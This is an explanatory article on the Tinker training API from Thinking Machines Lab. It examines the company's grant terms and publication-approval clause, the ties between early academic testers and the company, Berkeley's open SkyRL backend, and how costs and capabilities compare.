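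The company also refuses to pay overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, on grants of credits. If a university insisted on 50% of the value of a $50,000 grant, the researcher would have to find $25,000 elsewhere, get the charge waived or turn the grant down. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) allows up to $10,000 of the $100,000 in cash to go to overhead. The difference is understandable, since a university can't take a share of credits as it can of money.

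Researchers own what they produce. If they publish it, they must use the Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone copy and adapt the work with credit, or another open license that the company accepts. This requirement rules out journals that demand exclusive rights. The company separately gets a permanent, free license to use the papers, datasets and other results for any legal purpose, including training its models and improving its products. The company's license also covers unpublished work, so a group that kept a dataset of successful attacks private could not withdraw the company's right to use it.

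The approval clause matters most for academic independence. Researchers must send Thinking Machines Lab a copy of any work that uses company materials or "references us", and wait for written approval before publishing it. A paper on experiments with Tinker would normally name Tinker in its methods section, so the clause covers almost every paper from the program. Leaving the name out would make the experiments harder to repeat. Researchers also need approval to acknowledge the grant, but many journals require authors to disclose their funding.

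Sponsors of university research commonly get a month or two to read a draft and ask for the removal of confidential details. The safety terms set no time limit and no grounds for refusal, and disputes go to confidential arbitration. The wording would let the company block a result it disliked, though it may want only to protect its trade secrets and its name. The company has an interest in some of the results because it publishes its own open-weight models, including Inkling. A group that found a cheap way to strip Inkling's safeguards would need the company's permission to publish the finding.

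If a university signs a separate agreement with Thinking Machines Lab, that agreement overrides any standard terms that conflict with it, so the university's lawyers could ask for a deadline on the review or limit it to confidential information. Individual researchers have much less bargaining power. The company can change the standard terms during a project and treat continued participation as consent.

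The interactivity grants have the same clauses on licensing, reuse and approval. The announcement of the 2025 program mentions no expiry date, license or review, and the 2026 terms don't cover that program. The application forms or award letters may have added conditions. Jiang and colleagues named their research grant in their paper and released their code, but that doesn't show whether they needed approval first.

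## What academics said about access, and Berkeley's open version

The academics who praised Tinker at its launch talked mostly about engineering. Tyler Griggs, a Berkeley doctoral student who had tested it, complained that many RL services cater to businesses and don't let customers replace the training logic. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Griggs wrote that Tinker let researchers "ignore compute" and work on algorithms, data and environments (the programs in which a model acts and is scored). Chi Jin of Princeton made a similar point on launch day, writing that work like the group's theorem-proving trial had previously taken "a lot more effort" and that full-scale training and RL would come next.

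VentureBeat also reported that unnamed Stanford researchers considered their chemistry result out of reach without major infrastructure support. The strongest statement came from Eric Gan, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research rather than a university. He said he probably wouldn't have pursued his project without Tinker, because training across several machines had always been a barrier. None of these statements included a figure for the time or money saved.

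### Engineering, GPUs and money

A university group that wants to train a language model may be short of engineering time, GPUs or money. Tinker helps most with the engineering, because Thinking Machines Lab splits the model across machines and recovers from failures. Users still have to get the algorithm right. The company acknowledged at launch that good results depend on many details, and it released the Tinker Cookbook, a free library of working training scripts, to help with them.

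How much Tinker helps with a shortage of GPUs depends on the size of the model. According to the University of Virginia's lesson, LoRA cuts the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model to an estimated 16 to 20 gigabytes. One 24-gigabyte graphics card is enough, so a student whose desktop computer has one can train a small model without Tinker.

Large models need more hardware. The release notes for *SkyRL*, from Berkeley's NovaSky team, include an example of LoRA training on a 235-billion-parameter model with four H100 nodes, normally 32 GPUs. That is twice the 16 GPUs the Princeton group used for its code prover, and few groups could keep that many free for one experiment. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 32 GPUs cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day.

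Tinker still costs money, but it lets a group pay for a single experiment instead of a cluster. Credits cover the cost for a while. Once they run out, a group without a budget again can't pay for experiments, though it now has working scripts.

The groups that Thinking Machines Lab named at launch were better off than some. Griggs has a fellowship from Amazon, according to the personal page *Tyler Griggs*, and SkyRL's project page lists computing support from Anyscale, Databricks, Nvidia, Lambda Labs, AMD, AWS, Modal and Daytona. For a group with that many donors, engineering may well have been the main obstacle. A college with no GPUs and no engineers might gain more from Tinker but would also depend on it more. None of the launch testimony came from such a college.

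### Early access and other ties

All the speakers had used Tinker before the public could, when it was free, and they judged its convenience before they had seen a price.

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (2025) discloses that, in return for access, the nonprofit supplied bug reports and let the company use its name in the launch announcement. The university groups may have had similar arrangements. Such arrangements are a common way to test a new product and give the company useful criticism in private, but they also mean that the published comments came from people the company had chosen.

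Princeton had closer ties to the company. Goedel-Prover-V2's first author, Yong Lin, joined Thinking Machines Lab after a postdoctoral position at Princeton. Jin announced the move on 7 November 2025, five weeks after praising Tinker. Danqi Chen, whom ML Anthology's *Lin, Yong* lists as a co-author of the paper with Lin and Jin, spent the 2025–26 academic year on the company's technical staff, according to the home page *Danqi Chen*. Jin joined OpenAI in January 2026 while on sabbatical. These ties make Jin's praise less independent than a professor's comment on an outside product would normally be, but they don't cast doubt on the trial's scores.

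The groups' later work is better evidence than their statements at launch, and it is mixed. Jin promised full-scale training and RL, but neither appears in the Princeton group's next two papers, and the one that trained a model used other software. At Berkeley, Griggs and colleagues spent much of the following year building their own version of the service. They evidently thought the commands were well designed but didn't want to depend on one company to run them.

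### SkyRL tx

On 6 October 2025, five days after Tinker's launch, Moritz and Griggs (2025) and the rest of the SkyRL team released SkyRL tx, a free, open-source backend for the Tinker API. Anyone with suitable hardware can use it to run a service like Tinker. The team warned that it was experimental and needed a lot more work.

SkyRL tx has four parts. *Tutorial*, a 2026 guide on Google's developer forum, explains how they handle a request. Suppose a student's script calls `forward_backward`:

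1. The request server receives the call, stores it in the database and returns an identification number. The script uses the number to ask for the result later.
2. The database holds the queue of waiting requests, along with records of the models and their saved states.
3. The engine checks the queue, combines requests from different users into batches and passes them on.
4. The worker holds the model and the optimizer's running averages. It computes the loss and the gradient.

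Each engine serves one base model with many adapters, so a student who wants a different base model needs another engine and enough GPU memory for that model.

Moritz and Griggs suggested thinking of such a system as a program for generating text that can also compute gradients. Most RL software uses separate programs for generation and training, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.48, the ratio p/q is 0.96, and the RL update is computed as if the model had changed when it hasn't. A single program would avoid this mismatch and the need to copy new parameters from one program to the other after every update.

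The team later gave up part of this advantage. The GPU backends it added in February 2026 generate text with vLLM, a separate free program, so they still have to copy parameters to it.

The first version could train models but couldn't do RL from start to finish. Moritz and Griggs (2025) added this ability on 3 November and demonstrated it with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H100 GPUs. They ran a script from the Tinker Cookbook against their own machine instead of the company's, with a dummy value in place of the account key. On 1 January 2026 they released a version that could spread a model over several machines and accept custom loss functions.

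### Tinker scripts on a group's own GPUs

In February 2026 the team brought the Tinker API to its main training library. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced that any Tinker script could run on a user's own GPUs "with zero code changes". This refers to the training code. Users still have to install the software, start a server and choose a model that SkyRL supports.

The February release also supported full-parameter training, which Tinker doesn't offer. A group could run the same script with both LoRA and full-parameter training to check whether LoRA was limiting its model's performance. But users who train all the parameters can't share one copy of the model.

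Griggs and colleagues proposed the Tinker API as a shared standard, a larger aim than copying one product. They wrote that when researchers publish a new post-training method, the code runs only on the software they used, and moving it to another system takes days or weeks, if anyone does it at all. Under the proposal, researchers would write the algorithm above the API, and the backend below it would split the model across GPUs, manage the gradients and copy new parameters to the sampler. They compared this to OpenAI's text-generation API, which many other providers adopted, so that programs written for one provider could use another.

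This seems to be starting to happen. In the guide on Google's forum, a Cookbook script for mathematics problems runs on Google's own TPU chips. Another company, Fireworks AI, also offers Tinker-compatible commands. Its *Full parameter RL tuning* describes a preview, with a waitlist, that updates all of a model's parameters. But one company, Thinking Machines Lab, still sets the standard. If it changes or adds a command, everyone else has to follow or let their version differ from the original.

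SkyRL was in active development in late 2026. The team had merged SkyRL tx and its older training library into one package, and in July NovaSky (2026) released version 0.3.0, which supports training several adapters through the Tinker API and SFT without it. Version 0.4.0 followed later in the year. The project page lists outside projects on biomedical reasoning, computer terminals and finding the relevant code in large programs, which suggests that people beyond Berkeley use SkyRL, but the page doesn't show how many of these projects use the Tinker commands.

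Berkeley's open version is also partly the work of Anyscale, a company whose founders created Ray, a free system for spreading AI programs over many machines. *SkyRL-v0.1* (Griggs, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) credits 14 people, eight at Berkeley and six at Anyscale. Two of the three people named on the February announcement also came from the company. Philipp Moritz is one of its founders, and Eric Tang is an engineer there, according to Google Cloud's *Eric Tang*. Anyscale also runs a commercial platform, and NovaSky publishes a guide to using SkyRL on it, so the company gains when researchers train models outside Tinker. Since the code is open, a group that starts on Anyscale's machines can move its work to another provider or to a university cluster.

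### Objections to relying on Tinker

| | Tinker | SkyRL | Fireworks AI preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | the company's | the user's own or rented | the company's |
| Parameters trained | LoRA adapters only | adapters or all parameters | all parameters |
| Access | open to all | free software | waitlist |

Tinker relies on LoRA, which limits anyone who wants to teach a model a large body of new material. Thinking Machines Lab says in its documentation that LoRA performs as well as full-parameter training in many important cases. In other cases, a group that has the hardware or can pay for it can move its script to a backend that trains all the parameters.

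Thinking Machines Lab can also retire a model in the middle of a research project, as it did with the Llama series in June 2026. This is less disruptive than losing a closed model because the base weights are public and users can download the adapters they have trained, as Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* points out. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, argues that open-model businesses make money from convenience rather than from hiding the weights. SkyRL has supported Llama 3 models since January 2026, so the Stanford chemistry experiment could move to it.

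However, an adapter only works with its base model. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up 140 gigabytes, so a group needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs to generate text with it, and more to train it. A group that chose Tinker because it had no GPUs would own its adapter but couldn't use it until it found another provider to run the base model.

The cost after the credits end is harder to judge, because running SkyRL also costs money. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour. On Tinker, $16 pays for generating and training on about 15 million tokens with Qwen3-8B at the November 2026 prices. To match that, the rented machines would have to process about 4,300 tokens per second without a break. If they were busy only 30% of the time, they would have to process about 14,000 per second while working, because rented GPUs cost the same when idle. SkyRL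 is probably much cheaper for researchers at a university that already owns the machines, because the university has paid for them whether anyone uses them or not.

In the training step shown in the guide on Google's forum, 16 TPU chips took 166 seconds to generate about 496,000 tokens and update a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a speed of about 3,000 tokens per second. Generating and training on the same number of tokens would cost 52 cents on Tinker with Qwen3-8B, a model 13 times as large. To beat that price, the 16 chips would have to rent for less than about $11 an hour in total. The guide is a demonstration, and a tuned system should be considerably faster, but a small research group may not have anyone to tune it.

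The same step also wasted attempts on half of the problems, where the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect and it therefore learned nothing. NovaSky's July release can discard such problems and keep sampling until the batch is full of useful ones. This makes each update more informative, though the group still pays for the discarded attempts.

Other changes in that release directly increase speed. When an agent works through a task in many turns, the machine that handled the earlier turns has kept its intermediate calculations, so it is faster to send the next turn to the same machine. By default, SkyRL assigns tasks to machines by a fixed formula, which can leave some overloaded. A new option assigns each new task to the least busy machine and keeps it there. In NovaSky's test on tasks that averaged more than 40 turns, this increased the text generated per second by up to 1.4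 times. Packing training examples by their total length instead of their number at least doubled training speed on common mathematics and agent tasks. Tinker users get such improvements without doing anything, but only when Thinking Machines makes them, and their bills fall only if the company lowers its prices.

Some research requires access to a model's internals. A researcher might want to record the activity of one layer while the model processes a false statement, or to penalize a certain pattern of activity during training. Tinker's commands return text, token probabilities and losses, so they can't support either experiment. A user can make the recording after training by downloading the adapter and running it with the public base model on other hardware, but the penalty has to be applied during training. A group that knows SkyRL well could add the penalty by changing the worker's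 code, but its script would no longer run on Tinker, because the Tinker API has no command for such a penalty.
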